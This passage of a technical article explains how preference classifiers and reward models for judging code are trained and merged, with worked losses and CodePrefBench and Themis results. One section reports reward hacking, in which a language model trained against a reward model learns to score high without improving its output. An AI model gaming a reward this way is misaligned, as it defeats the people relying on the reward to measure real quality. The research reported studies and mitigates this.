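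For another 54,969 pairs, an LLM inserts bugs into an existing solution. Paul and colleagues told the LLM to keep the general shape of the code and to avoid names or comments that would reveal the bugs. These pairs need no judge because the way they are made determines the label, provided that the original works and the inserted change breaks it. They did not use this method for security, and told the LLM not to add vulnerabilities or memory leaks.

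### Measuring efficiency

A tool can label efficiency pairs by running two working solutions to the same problem on the same input and recording the time or memory each one uses. Themis includes 38,603 such pairs from two collections of solutions to programming problems. In each pair, the chosen program is at least five times as efficient as the rejected one, a gap that is unlikely to come from noise in the measurements alone. In the smaller collection, the same person wrote both programs in a pair, which removes some differences in style that a model might otherwise learn to treat as signs of speed.

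Measured labels still depend on the input. Liu and colleagues describe two programs that look for a repeated item in a list. One stops as soon as it finds a repeat but copies part of the list at every step. It is faster when a repeat occurs early. In a long list with no repeats, it cannot stop early, and the copying could make it slower than the other program. The label therefore records which program was faster on the chosen test, and a careless choice of test can reverse it.

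Code has to run on demand to be measured, so these pairs are short, self-contained solutions. For ordinary project code, Themis uses LLMs to judge whether a commit made the program faster. CodeFavor relies on its critic for all its efficiency training pairs, including the word-counting one.

### Why security is harder to label

Unlike speed, a program's security can't be measured directly, because a test can show that one attack works but not that every attack fails. The chosen program in a preference pair only has to be safer than the rejected one, but different checks can still rank the two programs differently.

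Program A in the database example joins strings to build its query. Suppose an LLM tries to fix it by deleting every apostrophe from the user's input. A test that tries the attack string will pass, but a static analyser will probably still raise a warning because the program still joins strings. A user who searches for O'Reilly will find nothing, since the program now looks for OReilly. Whether this version is labelled as the chosen program depends on which check is used.

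Security labels come from three kinds of evidence. One is a real vulnerability and the patch that fixed it. Someone's decision to fix the flaw is good evidence that it mattered. But known vulnerabilities with clean patches are scarce, and a patch may be incomplete or include unrelated changes.

Another way to make a training pair is to match a program that an analyser warns about with one that it doesn't. This takes little work and is consistent, but the pairs leave out the many flaws that analysers miss.

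The third method uses an LLM to write the fix. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (Saqib, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) collects pairs of insecure and secure programs from leading LLMs, along with an explanation of each flaw and its repair. This method can cover any weakness that a model can describe, including ones that rarely appear in public patches. But the "secure" program may still be open to attack, and unless a tool or a person checks it, the label is only as reliable as the model's knowledge.

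Liu and colleagues combined LLM rewriting with an analyser's checks to make the security pairs in CodePrefBench. The LLM rewrote programs that the analyser had flagged, and they ran the analyser again to make sure that the warning had gone. They describe no such check for CodeFavor's training pairs, where the critic's opinion is the only evidence that a revision is safer. They also do not report how many of the 62,236 training pairs concern security.

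Two of Themis's sources deal with security, one with 37,690 pairs and the other with 1,354, and together they make up about 11% of the dataset. Both are synthetic. For the larger one, tasks were designed from the CWE catalogue to make a model write vulnerable code, and the fixes were then generated.

Some of the commits also concern security, but Paul and colleagues give only one total for all five criteria. In their benchmark, which they mined the same way, about 22% of the commit pairs are about security. If the training commits have a similar mix, they add roughly 28,000 security pairs, for a total of about 67,000, or just under a fifth of the dataset. More than half of those 67,000 would still be synthetic.

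## How the classifier is trained and how it decides

CodeFavor's pairwise classifier is an ordinary LLM that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned to compare two programs and answer with a single letter. Paul and colleagues also start from an LLM, but train it to give each program a number. Both designs use the same basic loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. They differ mainly in whether the model receives both programs before it produces an output.

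### Choosing between two letters

The classifier's input has four labelled parts in a fixed order: the instruction, Program A, Program B and the criterion. Like any LLM, the classifier then assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The decision rule looks at only two of them:

choose A if P("A" | x) > P("B" | x), and otherwise choose B

Here x stands for the whole input. The probabilities come from logits, raw scores that the model computes for each possible token. Call the logits of the two letters a and b. If the other tokens have negligible probability, as they should after training, then

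P("B" | x) = eᵇ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = σ(b − a), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

Given the two database queries from the SQL injection example and the criterion "the code should be secure", the classifier might give "A" a logit of 1.2 and "B" a logit of 3.0. The difference is 1.8, so the probability of "B" is σ(1.8), or about 0.86, and the classifier chooses "B", the parameterised query.

The standard loss for predicting a token is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labelled answer:

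loss = −log P(labelled letter | x)

If the label is "B", the loss in this example is −log 0.86, or about 0.15. If the label is "A", the loss is about 1.95. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over all the pairs.

Each pair pushes the two logits apart with a gradient of size 1 − P(labelled letter). For this pair, that is 0.14 if the label is right and 0.86 if it is wrong, so a wrong label has about six times the effect of a correct one. Once a model has learned to recognise SQL injection, each of the critic's wrong labels therefore affects it much more than each correct one. Correct labels on similar pairs can still outweigh an occasional mistake.

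Liu and colleagues trained on eight A100 GPUs in batches of 32 sequences. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, peaked at 5 × 10⁻⁶ after 40 warm-up steps and then declined along a cosine curve. They used a lower rate for the Gemma models to keep training stable. The instruction, the criterion and both programs had to fit into a sequence of 2,048 tokens, which is enough for a pair of functions but not for two versions of a long source file.

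### Why every pair appears twice

Liu and colleagues include every training pair in both orders and change the label to match, which turns 62,236 pairs into 124,472 examples. If the better program always came second, a model could get a very low loss by answering "B" every time. With both orders included, a model that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time.

Swapping the pairs removes the incentive to always give the same answer, but it doesn't guarantee that the classifier treats the two positions alike. The model processes text from left to right, so its representation of Program B can include information from Program A, but not the other way round. The same two programs may therefore get different probabilities if their order is reversed.

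Suppose the safe query leads by 1.8 when it comes second and by only 0.6 when it comes first. The average lead of 1.2 comes from the code, and the order adds 0.6 when the query comes second and subtracts 0.6 when it comes first. If the code alone gave one program a lead of only 0.4, the same order effect would make the classifier pick whichever program came second. A user can cancel the effect by running the classifier in both orders and averaging the leads, which doubles the computation.

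CodePrefBench also balances the order of its pairs, so a classifier that always gave the same letter would score about 50%. But Liu and colleagues don't report how often their trained classifiers change which program they prefer when the order is reversed. That figure would be useful, because Mittal and colleagues found that some models trained specifically to judge scored more than 40 points lower when order effects counted against them.

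### Writing the reasoning first

Liu and colleagues also trained a generative version of each model, which explains its choice before making it. The prompt asks for brief feedback on whether the code meets the criterion, then a sentence naming the better program. A short set of rules extracts the verdict by searching for words such as "better" and "neither". If the rules find no verdict, or the model rates the programs equally, the answer counts as undecided and scores half a point. The classifier must pick a letter, so it cannot give an undecided answer.

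The generative model learns its answer one token at a time, with the cross-entropy loss added up over the whole text:

loss = −Σ log P(tₖ | x, t₁, …, tₖ₋₁)

Each t is a token of the target answer. Most of these tokens presumably come from the short explanations of why one program is better, which the critic's training examples contain. Only a few tokens state the verdict, so much of the training goes into learning to write the explanation. But writing an explanation lets the model work through intermediate steps, such as noting that one program's loop runs n times and the other's only √n times, before it says which is faster.

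Liu and colleagues trained both designs on four base models, using the two data sources in four ways: commits alone, critiques alone, both together, and a merger of two separately trained models. The table shows how often each design scored higher in the 16 comparisons, and the average difference.

| Score on CodePrefBench | Generation higher | Classification higher | Tied | Average advantage of generation |
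|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 6 | 9 | 1 | −1.9 points |
| Efficiency | 14 | 2 | 0 | +4.1 points |
| Security | 13 | 2 | 1 | +2.9 points |
| Average of the three | 13 | 3 | 0 | +1.7 points |

Generative versions outperform classifiers most clearly on efficiency. Most of their advantage on security comes from Gemma 2 9B, whose generative versions beat its classifiers by 4 to 13 points. Across the other three base models, the average advantage on security is only 0.7 points.

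Classification's lead on correctness also depends on the data. Four of its nine wins came from training on commits alone, where the generative models did no better than guessing. In the other 12 comparisons, generation won six, classification won five and they tied once. So explanations seem to hurt accuracy on correctness mainly when the models can learn little about it from the training data.

Explanations also cost more, because the classifier produces one token while the generative model writes a paragraph. Liu and colleagues estimate that their Mistral Nemo classifier costs about 1/34 as much per pair as Llama-3-70B, which writes out its reasoning. If cost is proportional to size, the difference between 70 billion and 12 billion parameters accounts for a factor of about six, and the writing accounts for another factor of about six. On this rough estimate, a developer would pay six times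 as much for an average gain of 1.7 points. This is poor value for filtering a large dataset but may be worthwhile when a person wants to check the reason for a verdict.

### A score for each program

A scalar reward model scores each program separately, so its training needs a rule that turns two scores into the probability that one program is preferred to the other. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model (1952). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes reward models based on it as the most common type.

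The idea is to give each program a positive strength and to let its chance of winning be its share of the total. If Program A has a strength of 2 and Program B has a strength of 6, B wins with a probability of 6/8, or 75%. A neural network can output negative numbers as well, so the model treats its score r as the logarithm of the strength. The probability that B wins is then

P(B beats A) = eʳ⁽ᴮ⁾ / (eʳ⁽ᴬ⁾ + eʳ⁽ᴮ⁾) = σ(r(B) − r(A))

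and the loss for a preference pair is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the model scores the query built by joining strings at 0.4 and the parameterised query at 2.2. The difference is again 1.8, so the probability is 0.86 and the loss is 0.15, as with the classifier.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so 100.4 and 102.2 give the same loss as 0.4 and 2.2. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2023) explains that adding a different constant to the scores for each instruction doesn't change the loss. Scores are therefore comparable only between programs for the same instruction. Two models trained on the same pairs can also end up with different scales, which causes problems when someone merges them.

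Paul and colleagues found that it matters whether the score comes directly from the network or the model writes it out as text. On their benchmark, R3-Qwen3-8B, which reasons in text before grading a program, reached only 43.2%, while Themis-RM-8B, which has the same number of parameters, reached 89.8%. The two models had different training, so the format can't explain the whole gap, but Paul and colleagues attribute part of the weakness of such models to written scores being too coarse. A model that grades in whole numbers will often give two similar programs the same mark. Writing text is much less of a handicap when the model sees both programs and only has to name the better one, as in CodeFavor.

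### Why only the classifier can go round in circles

Scalar scores rule out circular preferences by simple arithmetic. For any three programs,

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

A classifier that scores each program separately and compares two programs by subtracting their scores cannot rank A above B, B above C and C above A. All three differences would have to be positive, but they always add up to zero. Presentation order doesn't change which program ranks higher either, since swapping two programs only reverses the sign of the difference.

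A pairwise classifier judges each pair separately, so its preferences can form a cycle. For example, it might prefer A to B by 0.5, B to C by 0.4 and C to A by 0.3. This could happen if it focused on a different flaw in each pair, such as a weak hash in one and a shell command in another. Training on consistent labels makes cycles less likely but cannot rule them out.

A consistent ranking can still be wrong. A scalar model that does not account for shell commands will rank every program that uses them too high, with no inconsistency to reveal the error. When comparisons form a circle, the user can at least tell that some of them are unreliable.

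### The extra terms in the Themis loss

Paul and colleagues add two terms to the Bradley–Terry loss. In its corrected form, the full loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − λ log P(chosen program | instruction, criterion) + μ (r(chosen) + r(rejected))²

The term with λ trains the model to keep predicting the text of the chosen program token by token, as an ordinary language model would. This is meant to preserve what the model has already learned about code, so that it doesn't overfit the preference labels.

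The term with μ keeps the scores near zero. Paul and colleagues adapted the training library TRL, whose documentation, Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, recommends a value of 0.01 for μ. With that value, scores of 0.4 and 2.2 add 0.07 to the loss, scores of 100.4 and 102.2 add about 410, and scores of −0.9 and 0.9 add nothing, although the difference is 1.8 in each pair. The term therefore pulls the midpoint of each pair towards zero and removes most of the freedom to add a constant to every score.

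The formula in the Themis paper has a minus sign before the last term, which is almost certainly a misprint. With that sign, the model could lower its loss without limit by adding ever larger constants to both scores. Hugging Face's documentation describes the term as something to minimise, and Paul and colleagues call it a "magnitude penalty" in their project notes. The error may come from the paper that introduced the term, since Eisenstein and colleagues print the same wrong sign there, although they say the aim is to push the sum towards zero.

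Removing both terms slightly lowers the accuracy of Themis-RM-8B on the Themis benchmark, from 89.78% to 87.23% overall and from 93.34% to 90.21% on security. Paul and colleagues did not test the terms separately. Their models also go through an earlier training stage on about 110,000 general preference pairs, and removing that stage as well as the two terms lowers overall accuracy to 85.14%.

When Paul and colleagues strengthened the penalty by raising μ to 0.1 or 0.5, accuracy fell, and the models became particularly bad at ranking many programs. One likely reason is that the penalty is harmless only for a single pair. With three programs for the same instruction, the scores in every pair can add up to zero only if all three scores are zero, and then the programs can't be ranked.

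### What the criterion contributes

Both projects state the criterion in the prompt, so one model can judge several qualities. Liu and colleagues tested how much their classifiers rely on the criterion by changing it at test time, and they also tested the effect of leaving comments in the code. The table gives accuracy on correctness, efficiency and security, in that order, for two classifiers trained on commits and critiques together.

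| Input | Mistral Nemo 12B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Specific criterion, no comments (the default) | 63.0 / 68.8 / 95.2 | 59.5 / 69.3 / 91.8 |
| Empty criterion | 64.8 / 64.5 / 82.6 | 55.0 / 60.8 / 73.9 |
| General criterion | 61.4 / 70.2 / 92.3 | 58.2 / 65.3 / 91.8 |
| Comments in testing only | 59.1 / 69.3 / 95.7 | 53.3 / 67.6 / 90.3 |
| Comments in training and testing | 52.1 / 64.5 / 94.7 | 60.5 / 67.6 / 79.2 |
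| Comments in training only | 55.8 / 57.4 / 94.2 | 63.2 / 60.2 / 80.2 |

Leaving the criterion empty reduced accuracy most on security. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 82.6% with Mistral Nemo and from 91.8% to 73.9% with Mistral 7B, or 26 and 37 more wrong answers on the 207 pairs. The classifiers can evidently judge security better than they do when the criterion doesn't mention it, much like the developers in the code review experiments. Even with an empty criterion, they chose the safer program much more often than chance.

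A general criterion restored most of the accuracy lost when no criterion was given. With Mistral 7B, it restored all the lost accuracy on security but only about half on efficiency, where accuracy was 60.8% with no criterion, 65.3% with a general one and 69.3% with a specific one. Developers who care about speed therefore have reason to mention it in the criterion.

Paul and colleagues put the criterion in a system prompt, before the instruction and the program. During training, 15% of the examples have no criterion, 20% list all five criteria and the remaining 65% name exactly one, so the model learns to work in all three situations. Training Themis-RM-8B without any criterion prompts lowered its accuracy from 89.78% to 87.88%. The drop was largest for readability (4.0 points) and speed (2.8 points), and was only 1.4 points for security.

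That is far less than the 12.6 and 17.9 points that CodeFavor's classifiers lost on security, but the experiments differ. Liu and colleagues removed the criterion from models trained with it, while Paul and colleagues trained a model without it, so that model had to learn to judge without being given one. The Themis benchmark also makes the criterion easier to guess. Many of its pairs come from commits with a single purpose, so if two programs differ only in a parameterised query, the criterion is almost certainly security.

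When Paul and colleagues gave the normal Themis-RM-8B a prompt at test time that listed all five criteria instead of one, it reached 88.16%, hardly better than the model trained without prompts. Most of the benefit of prompting therefore comes from telling the model which quality to judge, rather than from describing good code in general.

### Comments can mislead the classifier

Liu and colleagues normally remove comments from the programs before testing security, efficiency or correctness, since comments don't affect how code runs. Leaving them in lowered the average accuracy of both classifiers, Mistral Nemo and Mistral 7B. When comments appeared only in testing, most of the loss was in accuracy on correctness, which fell by 3.9 points with Mistral Nemo and 6.2 with Mistral 7B.

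Training on commented code didn't solve the problem. When both the training and test code had comments, average accuracy fell from 75.7% to 70.4% for Mistral Nemo and from 73.5% to 69.1% for Mistral 7B. Mistral Nemo lost 10.9 points on correctness and almost nothing on security, while Mistral 7B lost 12.6 points on security and gained one on correctness. These differences may partly reflect chance variation between training runs.

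Liu and colleagues suggest that the cause may be LLMs' bias towards their own text. In the database example, the comment "input is escaped here" above the joined string would be false, but a classifier that had learned to rely on comments might still choose that program. Removing comments is therefore a sensible precaution when judging security or efficiency, but not when judging readability, because comments affect how easy a program is to read.

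## Merging separately trained models

CodeFavor has two sources of training pairs, commits and critiques. Liu and colleagues combine them by default through model merging, in which they train one model on commits and another on critiques, then average the two models' weights. With all four base models, the merged classifier scored higher than one trained on a data mixture, meaning all the pairs together. But when Paul and colleagues merged five models, each trained on one criterion, the result was almost 11 percentage points less accurate than a single model trained on all the data.

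### Averaging weights and averaging predictions

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. If θ₁ to θₖ are the weights of k models with the same architecture, the merged weights are

θ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θₖ) / k

Each merged weight is the average of the weights at the same position in the k models. *Model soups* (Wortsman et al., 2022) popularised this method for fine-tuned models, and Liu and colleagues adopted it from there.

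An older way to combine models is an ensemble, which runs every model on the input and averages their predictions. Running an ensemble of k models takes k times as much compute as running one model, while running a merged model takes the same compute as running one.

A merged model, which averages the weights of two models, can give very different answers from an ensemble, which averages their outputs. Suppose a tiny model multiplies its input by a weight u and then by a weight v. Both weights are 2 in Model 1 and −2 in Model 2. Each model turns an input of 1 into 4, so the ensemble does too. But the average of 2 and −2 is 0, so the merged model gives 0 for every input, even though the original models always agree.

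This problem disappears if both models start from the same weights and training changes them only slightly. Suppose u and v both start at 2. One training run changes them to 2.2 and 1.9, and another changes them to 1.9 and 2.1. The models output 4.18 and 3.99, which average 4.085. The merged weights are 2.05 and 2.0, which give 4.10, almost the same as the ensemble.

Wortsman and colleagues explain the success of merging in a similar way. Models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights often end up in one low-error region, or "basin", as do the points between them. They cite experiments in which two image classifiers were trained from scratch with the same starting weights, differing only in the order of their training data. Averaging the two models gave accuracy no better than guessing, but it did no harm when they had shared the early part of their training. Fine-tuned models share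 all of their pre-training, but a high learning rate can still carry one of them out of the basin.

In their main test, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the image model CLIP 72 times with different training settings. The best single model classified 80.38% of ImageNet test images correctly, and a model made by averaging the weights of all 72 did slightly worse, at 79.97%. They then built a "greedy soup" by starting with the most accurate model and adding others one at a time, keeping each only if accuracy on held-out images didn't fall. The final soup contained five models and reached 81.03%, close to the 81.19% of an ensemble. Merging helped far more on unfamiliar kinds of images, such as sketches, where the average of all 72 models scored 51.45% and the best single model 47.83%. On text the gains were smaller, between 0 and 1.4 points across two language models and four tasks.

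None of this predicts whether a particular merge will work. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists a rigorous theory as an open problem, so developers have to test each merge.

### Merged reward models and wrong labels

*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averaged the weights of several scalar reward models trained on the same preference pairs, but with different data orders and settings such as the learning rate. The models judged summaries, and the preference labels came from a large language model, PaLM-L, rather than from people.

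To test the effect of wrong labels, Ramé and colleagues swapped the labels on a quarter of the training pairs, trained two models, and compared the merger of the two with an ensemble of them. The merged model reproduced fewer of the swapped labels. It was slightly less accurate than the ensemble on the correctly labelled training pairs, but more accurate on new summaries from other models. The gain on new summaries was at most about one percentage point in the example they plot.

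The explanation uses a simplified model with two layers, where the first detects features of the text and the second weights them in the score. A feature affects the score only if both layers have learned it. Suppose each training run learns a given feature with probability p. In an ensemble of many runs, the feature contributes in proportion to p, because it has its full effect in a fraction p of the models and no effect in the rest. In a merged model, averaging multiplies the feature's strength by p in each layer, so it contributes in proportion to p².

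For example, suppose 90% of runs learn that a good summary covers the main point, while 20% memorise a quirk that fits a wrong label. The useful feature counts 4.5 times as much as the quirk in the ensemble (0.9 against 0.2) and about 20 times as much in the merged model (0.81 against 0.04). Merging therefore suppresses errors that differ from run to run.

Merging doesn't suppress errors that every run learns, because then p is 1 and so is p². Ramé and colleagues give the example of models that all rely on the length of a summary, which the merged model would probably do too. The same limit applies to CodeFavor, whose two datasets both depend on the judgement of Llama-3-70B. If that critic regularly overlooks a type of vulnerability, both models can learn the mistake, and averaging them won't remove it.

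Random label errors may also be the less pressing problem, since merging adds to a tolerance that single reward models already have. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that single models stayed fairly accurate with 30% of their training labels flipped.

The largest gain in *WARM* came from using the merged model as a training reward. A language model trained with a reward model often learns to get high scores without writing better text, which researchers call reward hacking. Ramé and colleagues trained one summariser with a merger of six reward models and another with the best single reward model, and the first won 79.4% of the comparisons between their summaries. PaLM-L both judged those comparisons and labelled the training data, so the figure measures agreement with PaLM-L, not with people. Merging ten models delayed reward hacking further but didn't raise the peak quality.

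Other researchers have had broadly similar results with exceptions:

- In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024), merging two training runs slightly improved an ordinary scalar model. Among models that predict a spread of scores, merging clearly improved one version and made another worse, and the two versions differed only in their training loss.
- *Merge and Guide* (2025) covers value models, which score partly written text to steer a language model's next words. The merged models did about as well as ensembles.
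- *UMM-RM* (2025) describes a reward model with several parallel blocks, called experts, that the researchers average into one block after training. The averaged model resisted reward hacking better than an ordinary reward model did.

### One model per data source

In *WARM*, every model learned from the same pairs. Ramé and colleagues suggested merging models trained on different datasets as a next step, which CodeFavor does. The table gives each classifier's average accuracy (in %) over correctness, efficiency and security on CodePrefBench, whose labels come from tools.

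| Base model | Commits alone | Critiques alone | Data mixture | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 76.6 | 75.3 | 75.6 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 68.8 | 72.2 | 72.2 | 74.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 73.0 | 73.3 | 71.8 | 75.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.3 | 74.5 | 73.5 | 74.3 |

Merging beat mixing by 0.8 to 3.6 points, which Liu and colleagues report as a relative improvement of 1.1% to 5.0%. This is partly because mixing worked badly. The mixed classifier had three times as many training pairs as the one trained on commits, but it didn't beat the better of the two single-source classifiers with any base model. Merging beat the better single-source classifier with three base models but not with Mistral 7B, where the classifier trained on critiques alone scored 74.5% and the merged one 74.3%.

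For Mistral Nemo, merging separately trained classifiers gave a better efficiency score than training one classifier on the mixed data. The classifier trained on commits scored 79.3% on efficiency, and the one trained on critiques scored 70.5%. Merging the two produced a score of 76.1%, while mixing their training data produced 68.8%, lower than either classifier alone. The merged classifier therefore kept most of the commit-trained classifier's lead over the critique-trained one.

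But with Mistral Nemo, the merged classifier scored 58.0% on correctness, 5 points below the mixed classifier's 63.0%. CodePrefBench has nearly twice as many correctness pairs as efficiency pairs, so the mixed classifier got about four more of the 1,219 pairs right overall. The merged classifier has the higher average only because the average gives the three criteria equal weight. With the other base models, the merged classifier has the higher average and also gets about 11 to 30 more pairs right.

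Mistral 7B shows the opposite pattern on efficiency. The model scored 69.3% when trained on commits alone, and mixing the commits with critiques kept that score, but merging the separately trained models lowered it to 64.8%, the same as training on critiques alone. Merging can therefore lose a skill that mixing would have kept, and the single-source scores don't predict this loss.

Merging helped most consistently on security. Merged classifiers beat mixed ones with every base model, by 1.4 to 4.4 points, or three to nine of the 207 pairs. They also beat both single-source classifiers with every base model, although with Mistral Nemo the lead over commits alone was a single pair. On the 145 pairs for which developers chose the program they would rather use, merging gained up to 4.2 points with three base models and made no difference with Mistral 7B.

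The case for merging is weaker for the generative models, which explain their choice before making it. Merging beat mixing by 0.6 points with Mistral Nemo and 2.2 with Llama 3, but lost by 0.4 with Gemma 2 and 1.1 with Mistral 7B. Mixing did better for generative models than for classifiers, beating the better single source with three of the four base models.

Liu and colleagues report one result for each model, without repeated training runs or error bars. The choice of test pairs alone gives each average a 95% margin of error of about two points. The margin is narrower for the difference between two models tested on the same pairs, but neither margin includes variation between training runs. The gains of 0.8 and 1.3 points could easily be due to chance, while those of 2.6 and 3.6 points are more convincing, as is the improvement in all four classifiers.

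### One model per criterion

Paul and colleagues tested merging on Themis-RM-8B. They trained five scalar reward models, each on the pairs for one criterion, merged them, and compared the result with the model trained on all the pairs without criterion prompts. Their benchmark's labels come from several sources, including accepted commits vetted by LLMs, test results and measured running times. The table gives accuracy in %.

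| Criterion tested | Model trained on that criterion only | Five models merged | One model trained on everything, without criterion prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 90.31 | 83.58 | 90.60 |
| Speed | 82.67 | 70.03 | 80.83 |
| Memory use | 83.74 | 73.18 | 91.00 |
| Readability | 71.11 | 62.36 | 82.05 |
| Security | 87.32 | 78.41 | 91.93 |
| Whole benchmark | – | 77.07 | 87.88 |

The merged model was less accurate on every criterion than the specialist for that criterion. On security, its accuracy was 78.41%, compared with the security specialist's 87.32%. Over the whole benchmark, it even scored lower than the correctness specialist, which scored 78.61%.

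Merging caused only part of the gap, because most of the specialists were already weaker than the model trained on everything. If each specialist judged only its own criterion, the average over the five criteria would be 83.0%, compared with 87.3% for the single model and 73.5% for the merged one. So about 4 of the 14 points were missing before the merge, and the other 10 were lost in it. The first 4 were probably missing because pairs about one criterion also teach a model something about the others.

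Even so, the merged weights form a working model, unlike the toy model that gave 0 for every input. On each criterion, the merged model beat the average of the five models that went into it. But it lost much of each specialist's strength. The security specialist scored 17.0 points higher on security than the other four models on average, and the merged model kept 48% of that lead. It kept 56% of the corresponding lead on correctness, 40% on speed, 25% on readability and 23% on memory use.

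Paul and colleagues think the likely cause is that the five models score on very different scales. Suppose a user asks which of the two database queries is more secure. The security model gives the parameterised query a score of 1 and the joined string −1. The speed model favours the joined string and uses a wider scale, giving it 3 and the parameterised query −3. The average is 1 for the joined string and −1 for the parameterised query, so the less secure query ranks higher. Dividing the speed model's scores by 10 would not change its own rankings, but the parameterised query would then rank higher, with an average of 0.35 against −0.35.

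The example averages scores rather than weights. The two methods are equivalent if the models differ only in their final layer, and roughly equivalent if the models' weights are close together.

The models' score scales can diverge because the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between a pair's scores widens, even after the model ranks the pair correctly. A gap of 4 gives a loss of 0.018, and a gap of 8 gives 0.0003. The final scale therefore depends on how easy the training pairs are and how long training lasts. Paul and colleagues add that their penalty on large scores was too weak to prevent the problem. The penalty acts on the midpoint of the two scores, so it does not directly limit the gap.

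The explanation is plausible, and it would explain why the merged model kept much more of some strengths than others. But it doesn't explain why CodeFavor's merged classifiers did well. Their loss depends on the difference between two logits in the same way, so their scales could diverge too.

### Why the two results differ

The tests differ in several ways at once.

| | CodeFavor | Themis |
|---|---|---|
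| Models merged | Two | Five |
| Division of the training data | By source | By criterion |
| Output | A letter, or an explanation and a verdict | A score |
| Merging method | Plain average | TIES |
| Base models tested | Four | One |

TIES (Yadav et al., 2023) is a merging method designed to stop models from cancelling each other out. It subtracts the original weights from each model's weights to get the changes made by training, then keeps only the largest changes in each model. For each weight, it checks whether the remaining increases or decreases have the larger total, and averages only the changes in that direction.

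In *Altair-Nidhogg*, Khan, R and P (2026) provide some evidence about which differences matter. They worked with Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses among written options in one pass, much as CodeFavor's classifier chooses a letter. They trained specialists that each fixed one weakness, such as following instructions hidden in the text, and measured how much of each specialist's improvement survived a merge. The data is synthetic and labeled by LLMs.

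Merging more models preserved less of the improvement. Plain averages of two specialists kept a mean of 75% of it, averages of three kept 61%, and the average of four kept 52%, with a 95% interval of 38% to 64%. Two models each trained on all the data combined reached 120% and 116%, so they beat the specialists at their own tasks, as the full Themis model does.

TIES kept 64% of the improvement from four specialists (interval 50% to 76%), somewhat more than plain averaging. The choice of TIES alone is therefore unlikely to explain why Paul and colleagues lost accuracy, although results with TIES also depend on how many changes it discards and how strongly it applies the rest. Ensembles of Laya's specialists kept only 26% to 54%, so averaging predictions diluted the specialists' skills at least as much as averaging weights did.

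The way the data is divided probably matters too. Commits and critiques both cover several criteria, so both CodeFavor models learn something about security, and averaging reinforces what they share. In Themis, only one model in five trains on security pairs. By the p² argument from *WARM*, a feature learned by one model in five would keep a fifth of its strength in an ensemble but only a twenty-fifth in a merged model. Real models lose much less than this, as the Laya results show, but averaging still weakens knowledge that only one specialist has, just as it weakens errors memorised in only one run.

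Giving the more relevant model a larger weight could help, within limits. *DogeRM* (2024) describes merging a general reward model with language models fine-tuned for mathematics or code. Merging improved the reward model's judgement of mathematics, but accuracy fell when the added model's weight was too large.

Chance may also account for part of the difference between CodeFavor and Themis. When Khan and colleagues replaced one specialist with another trained using the same recipe, the share of the improvement kept by the four-way average changed by up to 8 points. Paul and colleagues report only one merged model.

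No experiment has yet separated these causes for code. Nobody has merged scalar models and pairwise classifiers trained on the same pairs, so the effect of the output format is unknown. The effect of dividing the data by criterion is also untested, but Paul and colleagues could check it by training one Themis model on commits and another on the remaining pairs, then merging the two. They could test their own explanation without new training by dividing each of the five specialists' final-layer weights by the typical gap between that specialist's scores, then merging the specialists again. If mismatched scales are the main problem, this should recover most of the lost 10 points.

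## How accurate the models are on efficiency and security

On CodePrefBench, the best general-purpose LLMs of 2024 picked the safer program in 98% to 99% of pairs and the faster one in about 80%. On a newer test, Themis-CodeRewardBench (2026), most existing reward models picked the safer program 50% to 75% of the time. The newer test reuses security pairs from the older one, and the reward models did badly on those too, so harder questions are not the main reason for their lower scores.

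### How CodePrefBench labels its pairs

CodePrefBench contains 1,364 pairs in four groups.

| Group | Pairs | The two programs | What decides the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | A person's solution and an LLM's failed attempt | Tests |
| Efficiency | 352 | Two working solutions of different speed | Count of processor instructions |
| Security | 207 | Flagged open-source code and GPT-4o's fix | Static analyser |
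| Developer preference | 145 | Two LLM solutions | Agreement among three developers |

For efficiency, Liu and colleagues used 121 programming tasks, each with solutions ranked from fast to slow. They paired solutions three steps apart in the ranking, which excludes near-ties.

The security data started with 351 Python programs from CyberSecEval, a benchmark in which an analyser had flagged each program as insecure. GPT-4o rewrote each program to remove the flaw, and the analyser checked the rewrites, which left 207 pairs of an insecure program and its safer version. GPT-4o also wrote a new instruction for each pair, and the analyser supplied the labels.

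### Results from 2024

The table gives accuracy in %. The average also includes correctness, and the costs are per pair judged, relative to CodeFavor's Mistral Nemo classifier.

| Judge | Efficiency | Security | Average | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 (123B) | 81.2 | 99.5 | 82.2 | – |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 78.3 | 99.0 | 82.2 | 1,200 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 79.9 | 98.1 | 81.2 | – |
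| Llama-3-70B (CodeFavor's critic) | 76.0 | 96.6 | 76.1 | 34 |
| CodeFavor classifier, Mistral Nemo 12B | 76.1 | 96.6 | 76.9 | 1 |
| CodeFavor classifiers, other three base models | 64.8–75.3 | 92.3–95.7 | 74.3–75.4 | – |
| Panel of three developers | 74.9 | 59.7 | 73.2 | 120,000 |

The security test was already too easy for the strongest models. Mistral Large 2 made one mistake in 207 pairs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made four. In one of those four, Claude wrote that both programs called `exec`, a function that runs text as code, when only one did.

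The models made more errors on efficiency. In one pair, Mistral Large 2 preferred a loop that takes n steps over one that takes √n steps because the slower code was "straightforward". With 352 pairs, a score of 80% has a margin of error of about four points, so the test can't rank the leading models.

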